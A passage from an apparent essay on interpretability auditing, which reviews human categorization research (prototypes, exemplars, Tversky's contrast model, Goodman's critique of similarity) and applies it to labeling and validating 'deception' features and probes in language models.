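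The researchers also compared models by BIC, a score that penalizes extra parameters and where lower is better. In the immediate test, the exemplar model scored 39,952, a prototype model with rote memory 41,090, and a pure prototype model 45,304. The exemplar model still underestimated how well people did on ordinary new photographs. Nosofsky and colleagues suspect their description of the rocks left out some attributes that people had noticed.

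Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, found no such clear winner. They collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small photographs in ten everyday categories, including cats, ships and trucks. To measure similarity between images they tried five representations: the raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, and the internal numbers of three neural networks. The choice of representation affected how well the models predicted people's judgments far more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Prototype models that could reweight the dimensions did about as well as exemplar models. (The claim had been stronger in a preprint of the study, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, according to which prototypes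 outperformed exemplars.)

The two best representations came from networks trained to separate these same ten categories with flat boundaries, which favors prototypes. But prototypes were also competitive with raw pixels, where this explanation doesn't apply. In simulations by Battleday and colleagues, exemplar models had a clear advantage for complicated categories with few dimensions, but this advantage disappeared with many dimensions and plenty of examples.

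Nosofsky and colleagues object that the best prototype models had ten times as many adjustable weights as the exemplar model, and that nobody knows which cats and ships the participants had ever seen. The first objection is only partly convincing, because a simpler prototype model with about as many weights as the exemplar model also did comparably well. The second is harder to answer. The rock study controlled what people had seen, so it is the better evidence about what they remember.

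In an audit, prototypes and exemplars might often lead to the same result, because activations have thousands of dimensions. If the findings on photographs carry over, which model's activations are used to measure similarity could affect the result more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars.

An intermediate theory holds that people represent a category as several clusters, each with its own prototype. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that the context model is the special case of this theory in which every cluster has one member. Under this theory, "deception" might consist of one cluster for flat lies, another for selective truths and another for forged documents.

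### Choosing examples for validation

The passages that an auditor collects to test the label "deception" serve as remembered examples. If the concept is spread over several clusters, the auditor should sample the whole range of activation strengths and every cluster of activating passages, including the small ones. Sampling across activation strengths alone could miss a rare kind of deception.

The near-copies in the rock study also suggest keeping the test passages distinct from the ones used to write the label. If they are too similar, a good score may show only that the label fits the passages it was written from. Removing near-duplicates helps, and testing on a whole cluster that was left out while writing the label is a harder test.

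The auditor should also say who chose the examples and whose standard of similarity formed the clusters. Grouping passages by how close they are in the audited model's activations could produce different clusters from asking a judge model which ones mean similar things. As in the bluff example, two auditors using the same rule and weights can reach opposite verdicts because one's set of examples includes an extra lie and the other's an extra actor's line. Teachers also have to choose examples. In *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues used an exemplar model to look for the best photographs for teaching rock types, on the assumption that the selection affects what people learn.

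### Concepts as sets of inputs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when an autoencoder's features can match a category defined by its examples. They identify both a human concept and a feature with its extension. Several features can also work together as a unit, which is active only when all of them are. They distinguish three levels of match:

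- **Detection:** the unit is active on every member of the concept, apart from a part with zero probability. This is easy to satisfy, since a feature that is active on everything detects every concept.
- **Separation:** the unit is active on every member and on no other input in the data.
- **Approximation:** the unit's region closely fits the concept across the whole space of possible activations, including places where the data contain nothing.

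If the only pets in a set of images are dogs and cats, a feature that is active only on dogs and cats separates "pet" from everything else in the set. Approximation would also take account of pets missing from the set, such as goldfish. But it requires someone to decide how much each part of the space counts, and so how much it matters that the feature misses goldfish.

Their main theorem uses the convex hull, which for points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. One feature can separate a concept only if the hull of its members doesn't meet, or come arbitrarily close to, the hull of the non-members. This is because a standard feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If all the members are on one side, so is their whole hull, and the same holds for the non-members on the other side.

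The condition is weaker for a unit of several features. The members' hull must not contain any non-members, but it may overlap the non-members' hull. Each additional feature can cut away another part of the space, but the region where all the features are active still can't have dents or holes.

Drawing a scattered category on a sheet of paper shows how it fails. Statements sit further right the more false they are, and higher the more false their speakers think they are. Suppose the concept is "the speaker is mistaken". Its members are honest mistakes, which are false but believed true (bottom right), and failed lies, which are true but believed false (top left). The non-members are honest true reports (bottom left) and outright lies (top right). The members' hull is one diagonal and the non-members' hull is the other. The two diagonals cross in the middle, so no single feature can separate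 the members from the non-members.

Two features can pick out the members by cutting off the two non-member corners, which leaves a diagonal strip. But a half-true statement whose speaker thinks it is half true is also a non-member, because the speaker isn't mistaken, and it lies in the exact center, on the line between the members. No number of standard features can exclude this statement and keep both members. An exemplar rule can, because it can store the two corners separately without including what lies between them.

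The failure depends on the representation. If the model also computed the gap between truth and belief, the mistaken speakers would score high on that dimension and the others would score low, so one feature could separate them. Both definitions of deception pass the test when we plot all six texts by their four attributes, so the theorem doesn't favor either.

Some real categories are scattered. In *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues found that igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks form "disorganized and dispersed" groups when researchers map the rocks by similarity. People learned scattered categories better when they also had to learn the subtypes, but learned compact ones better when trained on the broad categories alone. By analogy, an auditor might have more success labeling kinds of deception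 separately than looking for one feature that covers them all.

Zhang and colleagues tested their geometry on artificial data, scoring each match by F1, which penalizes both missed members and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match. For a concept surrounded by others, the best single feature scored 0.405 and a unit of seven features scored 0.887. These are the best results from ten training runs, so a typical run may score lower. The theorem also doesn't cover Top-K autoencoders, a common design that keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input. Whether a feature is active then depends on how strong the other features are, and the region where it is active can have dents or be split into separate pieces. For 12 of 15 concepts in real data (ten classes of photograph and five star ratings of reviews), a single Top-K feature gave the best score.

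They then examined 36 autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a token as the concept because it leaves no room for disagreement. For each letter, they took the feature with the smallest extension that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to something like a "b" near the start. A rule describing it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

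## Concepts as shared and distinctive attributes

The prototype and exemplar rules both treat similarity as distance. If distance is the number of mismatched attributes, the poker bluff is as far from the outright lie as it is from the actor's line, because it differs from each in one attribute. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that distance is a poor model of many human judgments of similarity. He proposed that people weigh the attributes two things share against the attributes only one of them has. By that measure, the bluff is much more like the lie than like the actor's line.

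### The case against distance

Any measure of distance obeys three rules:

- **Minimality:** everything is at distance zero from itself, and nothing is closer to a thing than the thing itself.
- **Symmetry:** the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*.
- **Triangle inequality:** going from *a* to *c* directly is never longer than going through *b*.

Tversky doubted the first rule because people asked whether two stimuli are the same recognize some identical pairs more reliably than others. The third rule implies that if *a* is close to *b* and *b* is close to *c*, then *a* can't be very far from *c*. But Jamaica is similar to Cuba (they are neighbors) and Cuba was similar to Russia (they had similar politics), while Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

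The main target was the assumption that similarity is symmetric. People say that a son resembles his father, but seldom that a father resembles his son. Rosch had found that people prefer "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". In such comparisons, people usually put the less prominent item first, as the subject, and the more prominent one second, as the referent.

### The contrast model

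Tversky's alternative is the contrast model. If *A* and *B* are the sets of attributes that belong to *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = *θf*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A* − *B*) − *βf*(*B* − *A*)

Here *A* ∩ *B* contains the attributes they share, *A* − *B* those that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of attributes is, and the weights *θ*, *α* and *β* determine how much each set matters. Tversky assumed that people focus on the subject of a comparison, so its distinctive attributes count for more and *α* is larger than *β*.

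To apply this to the invented texts, let *f* count attributes, with *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2. The outright lie has all four attributes. The bluff has three, because the hearer has agreed to be misled, and the actor's line has two.

| Comparison | Shared | Only in the first | Only in the second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff to outright lie | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Outright lie to bluff | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
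| Bluff to actor's line | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Actor's line to bluff | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |

The bluff is now closer to the lie, and it is more similar to the lie than the lie is to the bluff. An auditor who asks a judge model "How similar is this text to a plain lie?" might therefore get higher ratings for borderline texts than one who asks "How similar is a plain lie to this text?"

The result depends heavily on which properties count as attributes. If we record the fourth attribute as "hearer has agreed" instead of "hearer has not agreed", the bluff scores 2.2 against both the lie and the actor's line. If we also replace "meant to be believed" with "not meant to be believed", the scores swap, to 1.2 against the lie and 2.8 against the actor's line. All three codings contain the same information, and counting mismatches gives the same answer for each. The contrast model doesn't, because an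 attribute raises the score when both items have it but not when both lack it. Tversky acknowledged that any test of the theory presupposes an interpretation of the attributes. Someone still has to decide which ones to list, a problem the philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised about similarity in general.

The usual scores for feature labels use the same idea. Tversky also described a ratio version, which divides the shared part by the sum of the shared part and the two weighted distinctive parts. Let *A* be the set of inputs that activate a feature and *B* the set that show the concept, with *α* weighting the inputs only in *A* and *β* those only in *B*. With *α* = *β* = 1, the ratio is IoU. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, it is what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall. Reversing the weights gives their precision. An auditor who checks only the activating inputs has in effect set *β* to zero.

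### Countries, letters and vehicles

Tversky tested whether similarity judgments are asymmetric, using 21 pairs of countries. Israeli students considered one country in each pair more prominent. For every pair, most of another 69 students preferred to say that the less prominent country was similar to the more prominent one. For example, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse.

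The choice of sentence might only reflect habits of speech, so two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 20, with the countries in opposite orders for the two groups. *Studies of Similarity*, by Tversky and Gati, reports that North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2, and China's similarity to North Korea 13.1. Some pairs, including Japan and the Philippines, differed in the opposite direction. Overall, the asymmetry was statistically significant but averaged only 0.42 points.

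The letter experiment measured how often people confused two letters instead of asking how similar the letters seemed. Thirty-two people saw two block letters flash one after the other, each for about a millisecond on a noisy background, and pressed a key to say whether they were identical. One letter, known in advance, served as the standard. Some letters contain others, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. The contrast model predicts this difference if people treat the standard as the referent.

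A further study tested whether attributes could predict similarity. Forty students listed the attributes of 12 vehicles, and 48 others rated how similar the vehicles were. The number of shared attributes correlated with rated similarity at 0.68, the number of distinctive ones at −0.36, and the two together at 0.72. Accounting for how many students had mentioned each attribute raised the combined correlation to 0.87, a good fit given that the attributes and ratings came from different people.

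The weights also seem to change with the question. Tversky and Gati asked one group of students which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another group which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and in the second, 70% chose the Germanys as the more different pair. This makes sense if people attend more to shared attributes when they judge similarity and more to distinctive ones when they judge difference, because the students knew many attributes of both kinds for the Germanys. Feature labeling involves both kinds of judgment. An explainer model looks for what passages have in common, while some tests involve picking out the passage that differs, so the two steps could favor different attributes even if the same model does both.

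### Cosine similarity and the geometric reply

Researchers usually compare texts inside a model by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations. The angle is the same whichever list comes first, so cosine similarity can't show an asymmetry, such as the bluff being more like the lie than the lie is like the bluff. For the attribute codes, it is 0.87 between the bluff and the lie and 0.82 between the bluff and the actor's line, so it does rank the lie closer to the bluff.

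This limit applies to the auditor's measure, but not necessarily to the audited model. A language model's attention mechanism compares two tokens by transforming one into a "query" and the other into a "key" using different weights, so swapping the tokens can change the result.

Defenders of geometric models replied that distance could still explain similarity with some additions. Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that perceived dissimilarity depends on both distance and how crowded the space is around each item. If crowding around the subject counts for more than crowding around the referent, judgments become asymmetric. Some studies of how people identify letters and digits seemed to support this. But Corter (1987) objected in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis* that these studies had not manipulated crowding directly, so other properties of the characters might explain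 the results.

Nosofsky's reply was more general: many asymmetries reflect properties of individual items rather than of the relation between them. A symmetric similarity plus a separate bias for each item can produce them. Some algebra shows how close this comes to the contrast model. When *f* just adds up attributes, the formula becomes

*S*(*a*, *b*) = (*θ* + *α* + *β*)*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A*) − *βf*(*B*)

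The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the others depends on only one item. Comparing the bluff to the lie gives 2 × 3 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.8, while comparing the lie to the bluff gives 2 × 3 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. In this version of the model, the asymmetry comes entirely from the lie having one more attribute than the bluff. Asymmetric judgments alone can't show which side is right, and an auditor could keep a symmetric measure and add a correction for each text's prominence.

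Nosofsky's attention weights can similarly explain apparent violations of the triangle inequality. If people attend to geography when they compare Jamaica with Cuba and to politics when they compare Cuba with Russia, the judgments come from two differently stretched spaces, and the inequality needs to hold only within each. Tversky and Gati concluded that the effects they found were relatively small and that symmetry may be a good first approximation. The more useful lesson for an auditor is probably that attention shifts with the comparison.

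### Whether the other options change what looks alike

Tversky also claimed that how similar two things seem depends on what else is in the set. People sort the set into groups, and the attributes that separate the groups count for more in judgments of similarity. Being real doesn't help to sort a list of actual animals, but it does once the list includes a mermaid. Tversky called this the diagnosticity principle.

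In one test, students chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Two groups of 35 saw lists that differed only in the third country.

| Third country | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

With Poland on the list, the countries divided naturally into communist and non-communist, which put Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, the Scandinavian countries formed a group and left Austria with Hungary. Across 20 such sets, the average shift in the predicted direction was 9 percentage points.

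A less interesting explanation is that Norway split the Scandinavian vote. Students who thought Austria was most like a Scandinavian country could choose only Sweden when the third option was Poland, but could choose either Sweden or Norway when it was Norway. Sweden could therefore lose votes without anyone changing their view. The share of students choosing a Scandinavian country fell from 49% with the first list to 40% with the second. That is a fall of 9 points, or about three students in a group of 35, compared with 35 points for Sweden alone.

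Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated the two explanations by asking people to rank all the options as well as choose one. If similarity itself shifts, Hungary should rank above Sweden more often when Norway is present. If Norway only splits the vote, the order of Hungary and Sweden should stay the same. Their preregistered replications, which used larger samples than the originals, found an average effect of 4.75 percentage points on choices. When they used the rankings to remove vote-splitting, they found no sign of a remaining effect.

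Another of Tversky and Gati's results involved ratings, so vote-splitting can't explain it. On a 20-point scale, students rated neighboring countries an average of 0.57 points more similar when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. But ratings rose for seven of the eight American pairs and only four of the eight European pairs, so the evidence that context changes people's sense of similarity in this way is weak.

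Regardless of psychology, an auditor should still care about the other options, because in any multiple-choice test they determine which attributes are enough to find the right answer.

### Finding the text that doesn't belong

One way to test a feature without writing a label is to ask which of several texts is out of place. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted this from earlier tests with words. Their procedure, intruder detection, works as follows:

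1. Collect passages that activate the feature and divide them into ten bands by strength of activation.
2. Pick one band at random, draw four passages of 32 tokens from it, and highlight the activating tokens.
3. Add an intruder, a passage that activates some other feature but not this one. Highlight a similar number of its tokens at random.
4. Shuffle the five passages and ask a person or a judge model to pick the intruder.
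5. Repeat with new passages. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would score 20%.

The researchers tested 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and did the human part of the task themselves. They averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. Their scores were above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for about one in seven. The scores of one judge model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, correlated with the human scores at 0.84, although people generally found the features easier than the model did.

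The larger judge models agreed with each other slightly more (0.85 to 0.91) than with people (0.77 to 0.84). They may share a standard of similarity that differs a little from ours. The difference could also be noise, because the people answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models answered 100. Even a perfect correlation would show only that people and models find the same features easy. They could still disagree about which passage is out of place in the hard cases.

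Paulo and Belrose also tried intruders that activate the feature, but at a different strength from the other four examples. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, was near chance when the two strengths were close. It found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but a very strong one among four very weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that four strong examples make the pattern obvious, so the weak one doesn't fit, whereas four weak examples have no clear pattern, so the strong one looks like the best member of the set.

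### How the intruder sets the difficulty

Suppose the four activating passages are all lies by car sellers. If the intruder is a recipe, a judge can pick it out by topic without thinking about deception, so a feature for car sales and a feature for deception could both score perfectly. Intruders chosen only because they activate some other feature will often be as easy to spot as the recipe. An honest car seller's report is harder, because the judge has to notice that the statement is true or that the speaker believes it. If the intruder is an actor playing a car seller, only the speaker's intention and the audience's consent distinguish it from the lies.

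Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this problem in a model that predicts protein structure. Its inputs are chains of amino acids, and many of its features respond mainly to one kind of amino acid. Over 5,640 trials, their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the intruder 34.3% of the time. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted found it 36.3% of the time.

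In 150 trials, the most common highlighted amino acid happened to be the same in the intruder as in the genuine passages. The judge's accuracy on these trials was 15.3%, compared with 34.6% on other trials with the same features. So the judge seems to have relied on the amino acid's identity and done no better than guessing without it. The prompt's instruction to start from that identity probably made this worse. Jedryszek and Crook recommend matching intruders on the obvious attribute when testing for a subtler one.

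Even the highlighting can reveal the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook centered their genuine passages on the point of strongest activation, so an intruder with highlights in random places would look different. A program given only the positions of the highlights would have found such intruders 80.4% of the time. They instead copied the pattern of highlights from another genuine passage, which lowered the program's success rate to 20.4%. Paulo and Belrose did highlight random tokens in their intruders. The positions may not have revealed the intruders in their passages, but highlights on random words such as "the" could have.

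To test a deception feature, an auditor could start with intruders that match the feature's passages on topic, then use ones that are also false (an honest mistake), then ones that the speaker also knows are false (an actor's line). The accuracy of intruder detection at each step would show which attributes the feature's passages share.

### Beating chance by elimination

In a standard two-choice test of image models, people see the images that activate a feature most and those that activate it least, then decide which of two new images also activates it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could answer by working out what the feature does not detect. If all the least activating images show corn and one of the new images does too, people can choose the other one without knowing what the feature detects.

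To check whether the test measured only understanding of the feature, the researchers replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, at about place 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. If the test measured only understanding, people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials for features of ResNet-50, an image model, and 53.6% over 1,840 trials for features of a second model, ViT-B/32. Both results were significantly above chance.

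The difference between the two baselines matters more than their size. An earlier study had used the ordinary test to rank ResNet-50 as more interpretable, with 83% against 80%. Measured from their own baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points up and ViT-B/32 about 26, so the ranking reverses. (Colin and colleagues went on to compare six vision models with tasks that offer no options to eliminate.)

Intruder detection, by contrast, shows no set of inactive examples, but a judge can still pick out the intruder by an irrelevant difference. A similar control would help. Researchers could score a simple rule that uses only topic or word choice, as Jedryszek and Crook did with amino acids, and count only how much better the judge does than the rule.

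### Building contrast and context into models

Some researchers have built the contrast model into neural networks. This is difficult because networks learn through small adjustments, while membership in a set is all or nothing. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) addresses this by having the network learn a set of directions that serve as attributes. An input has an attribute if its activations point at least partly in that direction, and the strength of the match determines how much of the attribute it has. The network then uses the contrast formula to score the input against each stored prototype, and learns *θ*, *α* and *β* along with its other parameters.

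A single layer of this kind can compute "exclusive or", the logical pattern behind the concept "the speaker is mistaken", which no single standard feature could separate. Doumbouya and colleagues constructed such a layer, although training sometimes failed to find the solution.

Replacing the last layer of ResNet-50 raised its accuracy at recognizing bird species from 36.0% to 44.9% when the rest of the network was frozen, but only from 83.6% to 83.7% when the whole network was trained. The new layer also had more trainable parameters than the one it replaced, which may explain part of the gain.

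They also modified GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. When trained from scratch, one modified version reached a perplexity of 125.9, compared with 136.0 for the original, with 35% fewer parameters. In one setting that started from GPT-2's published weights, the modified model did slightly worse than the original, at 20.5 compared with 20.0. In that setting, the original could reuse its trained word representations in the last layer, while the replacement had to learn its prototypes from scratch.

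The trained networks ended up with *α* larger than *β*, as Tversky had assumed for people. That is suggestive, but the experiments measured accuracy at recognizing images and predicting words, not agreement with human judgments of similarity. The method also requires changing the model, so it doesn't directly help someone auditing an existing one. An auditor could instead treat the autoencoder features active on each text as that text's attributes and apply the formula to them. The attributes would then come from the audited model, but the auditor would still have to choose the weights.

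Two proposals from 2026 make similarity depend on context. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) is a mathematical framework for comparing documents given other documents as context. Its comparison function is symmetric, but swapping the reference document and the context document changes what is left to compare, so the result can be asymmetric without anyone choosing *α* and *β*.

In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) tested their proposal on a large set of human judgments. In the original task, a person saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each answer into odd-one-out questions, made up of the two chosen images and one rejected image, with the central image as context. One question showed a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe, with a deer as context.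 The person had rejected the canoe, but a model that ignores context rejects the dog, because the other two are vehicles.

The method uses the context image to reweight the directions in a model's activations before comparing the other three images. This resembles Nosofsky's attention weights. The table gives the share of questions on which each model agreed with the person. Guessing would score 0.33. "Human-aligned" models had already received extra training to match human similarity judgments.

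| Image model | Unmodified | Fixed adjustment | Adjustment that uses context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.687 |
| SigLIP | 0.471 | 0.582 | 0.682 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.685 |
| ViT | 0.386 | 0.460 | 0.539 |
| ViT, human-aligned | 0.579 | 0.585 | 0.672 |

For the human-aligned models, context added much more than the fixed adjustment did. Some of this gain comes from how the researchers built the questions. The "odd" image is defined as the one the person found less similar to the context image, so a model without the context lacks information it needs. Born and colleagues also point out that the conversion assumes the two chosen images resemble each other more than they resemble the rejected one, but nobody asked the participants whether they do. A deer, for example, may resemble a dog in one respect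 and a horse-drawn cart in another.

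## Why resemblance alone does not settle membership

The prototype, exemplar and contrast accounts all provide a way to measure how much a deer resembles a dog, once someone has listed the attributes and set their weights. Critics object that those choices then largely determine the result, and that similarity explains very little about why things belong together.

### The argument against similarity

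Nelson Goodman made this objection in a 1972 essay, "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which later appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin turned it against theories of concepts. The argument has three steps:

1. Any two things share countless attributes and differ in countless others.
2. How similar they are therefore depends on which attributes count, and for how much.
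3. So whatever selects the attributes explains why things belong together, and similarity itself does not.

To illustrate the first step, Murphy and Medin compared a plum and a lawnmower. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both take up space, and neither can hear well. Goodman made the point exact by counting membership in any possible group as an attribute. Among *n* things, any two then share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² attributes. The six invented texts about deception can form 63 groups, and any two texts appear together in 16 of them. By this count, the outright lie is as similar to the honest true report as it is to the misleading truth.

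Most of those groups are arbitrary, but allowing only attributes built from the four in the code doesn't help, as Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. Four yes-or-no attributes yield 65,536 different rules for sorting texts, including odd ones such as "false or meant to be believed, but not both". Any two texts with different codes get the same answer from exactly half of these rules. For the lie and the honest report, this follows from pairing each rule with the one that differs only in its answer for the lie's code. In every pair, one rule gives the two texts the same answer and the other gives them different answers.

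A defender of similarity can insist that only the four original attributes are real, not the compounds. This restriction is sensible, but it is a choice about which attributes count, and someone has to make it before any comparison starts.

Weighting the attributes by importance has the same problem, because importance depends on who is comparing and why. Goodman's example was luggage at an airport, which different people would sort differently. A passer-by may notice the bags' shape and color, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about their destination.

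Goodman compared similarity with motion. "It is moving" is incomplete until we say relative to what, and "these are similar" is incomplete until we say in what respect. Adding a frame of reference completes the claim about motion, but adding a respect makes the word "similar" redundant. If we say that two texts are similar in that their speakers know they are misleading, we have said only that both speakers know they are misleading.

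Goodman also showed that things can resemble each other in pairs without all having something in common. If one disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red, any two share a color, but no color appears on all three. The same could be true of 40 passages given to an explainer model to label by what they share. A single label would then misdescribe the set, even if every passage closely resembled several others.

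Murphy and Medin proposed that theories hold concepts together, so that people put a case in the category that best explains it. Hampton, in *Similarity and Categorization*, compares this to medicine. Doctors often know an illness first as a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms that patients share to varying degrees. If they discover the cause, such as an infection, the cause replaces the cluster as the test of who has the disease. Similarly, evasive wording might be a symptom of deception, and the intention to create a false belief might be the cause.

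A theory can tell an auditor which attributes to use, but auditors may hold different theories. One may think deception is wrong because it plants false beliefs, and another may think it is wrong because it breaks an understanding between speaker and hearer. They would still disagree about whether the poker bluff counts as deception.

### How comparing things selects the respects

Medin later co-wrote a partial defense of similarity. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that similarity is flexible but deny that it is arbitrary. They argue that people select the respects in which to compare two things while comparing them. People match up the parts of the two things, and what they notice about one suggests what to look for in the other.

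In one experiment, 24 students looked at pairs of drawings and typed what the two had in common and how they differed. Many of the drawings were ambiguous. One showed an object with three or four prongs, depending on whether a bump at the edge counted. Half the students saw it next to an object that clearly had three prongs, and the other half saw it next to one that clearly had four.

The students mostly interpreted the ambiguous drawing to match its neighbor. For each ambiguous drawing, they gave an average of 15.75 descriptions that fitted the neighbor they saw and 4.86 that fitted the one they didn't see. The pattern held even among the differences they listed, where the averages were 7.20 and 4.76, so looking for common ground doesn't fully explain it. For example, a student might write that the two objects differ because one has a bent fourth prong, which still assumes four prongs.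 When the drawings were clear, students instead mentioned what set a drawing apart more often than what it shared with its neighbor.

If language models behave in the same way, an explainer would interpret the bluff as a lie when it appears in a batch of lies and as a performance when it appears among lines from plays. An auditor could check for this by showing the explainer the same ambiguous passage among different sets of passages.

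Medin and colleagues also answer Goodman's claim that "similar" adds nothing once we name the respect in which things are similar. Most judgments of similarity combine many attributes, and the way they combine matters, as it does in Medin's context model. Calling two things similar also allows for shared attributes that nobody has found yet. For example, someone has reason to be careful around an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake, even though looks don't make a snake dangerous.

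These are good replies if the question is whether psychologists can use similarity to explain what people do. Goldstone (1994), in *The role of similarity in categorization*, similarly concludes that similarity can be constrained enough to give at least a partial account of many categories. But the experiment also shows that a thing's attributes may not be settled until the comparison begins, which is a problem for any account that starts from a fixed list of attributes. A regular pattern in how people select respects for comparison also doesn't show that those respects are the right ones for an audit, or that a judge model selects the same ones.

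### The pizza and the quarter

The psychologist Lance Rips reported in 1989 that people don't always put a thing in the category it most resembles, which suggests that membership isn't just a matter of similarity. Participants estimated the size of the smallest pizza and the largest quarter (a US coin), and then considered an object whose size was halfway between the two. Some had to say which category it belonged to, and others which one it was more similar to. The first group tended to choose pizza, but the second did not. By some later accounts, the second group found the object more similar to a quarter, and by Hampton's, they found it about equally similar to both.

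This is probably because people know something about how these objects are made. A mint makes every quarter the same size, so a much larger disc can't be one, whereas a cook can make a pizza of almost any size. In another of Rips's cases, an accident changed a birdlike creature until it looked like an insect. People judged it more similar to an insect but slightly more likely to be a bird.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but depends on the conditions. Smith and Sloman found in 1994 that the pizza result appeared only when people had to explain their choices aloud. Stewart and Chater (2002), in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, removed the background knowledge by using circles with a dot somewhere on the rim. The dots lay close together in one category and were spread out in the other. The test item had its dot halfway between the nearest members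 of the two categories. The study had 64 students learn the categories under various conditions. Those who saw the examples one at a time usually put the test item in the tighter category, which it resembled more. When the conditions made the difference in spread more obvious, students put it in the spread-out category, where an unusual member was more likely. So people seem able to judge membership either by resemblance or by how much a category varies.

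Hampton defends similarity more strongly and objects that Rips's cases were strange. People knew only the size of the pizza-or-quarter object, and the question offered only those two options. Hampton then reanalyzed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on typicality and membership for ordinary categories. For sports, typicality predicted people's membership decisions almost perfectly. For fish, people judged many items to be members more or less often than typicality predicted.

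Hampton also found that similarity can influence people when it shouldn't. In one description, the offspring of two zebras looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet. The animal is biologically a zebra, but only a third of participants agreed that it was really one.

*Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* reports an experiment in which people learned to sort unfamiliar shapes. One attribute was necessary for membership and others were only characteristic. People sorted the shapes by the necessary attribute but judged their similarity by the characteristic ones. The paper suggests that both judgments apply the same process to different attributes, whereas Rips had concluded that the processes differ. These interpretations are hard to decide between because, as Hahn and Chater (1998) point out, rule-based and similarity-based theories both come in so many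 varieties.

An auditor can learn from that dispute without settling it. Whether a passage is more like the lies or the honest statements is a different question from whether it is deceptive, and a judge model might produce different answers to the two. In the car example, the liar, the honestly mistaken seller and the actor all use the same words, so a judge model given only the sentence can't tell them apart, however well it measures similarity.

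### Two probes with perfect scores

Labeled data can't replace all these judgments of similarity. An auditor could collect texts, have people mark which ones are deceptive, and train two probes that both reproduce the marks perfectly, yet the probes could still have learned different concepts.

For simplicity, suppose the probes read the four coded attributes directly. Probe A adds 1 if the speaker knows the statement misleads and 1 if the speaker means it to be believed, and reports deception when the total is above 1.5. Probe B starts with the same sum, adds 2 if the hearer has not agreed to be misled, and reports deception when the total is above 3.5.

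| Text | Probe A's total | Probe B's total | Probe A | Probe B | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright lie | 2 | 4 | deception | deception | deception |
| Misleading truth | 2 | 4 | deception | deception | deception |
| Honest true report | 1 | 3 | not deception | not deception | not deception |
| Honest mistake | 1 | 3 | not deception | not deception | not deception |
| Actor's line | 1 | 1 | not deception | not deception | not deception |
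| Poker bluff | 2 | 2 | deception | not deception | disputed |

Both probes are 100% accurate on the five agreed texts. They disagree on the bluff because probe B classifies a text as deceptive only if the hearer did not consent, while consent makes no difference to probe A. The two definitions of deception differed in the same way.

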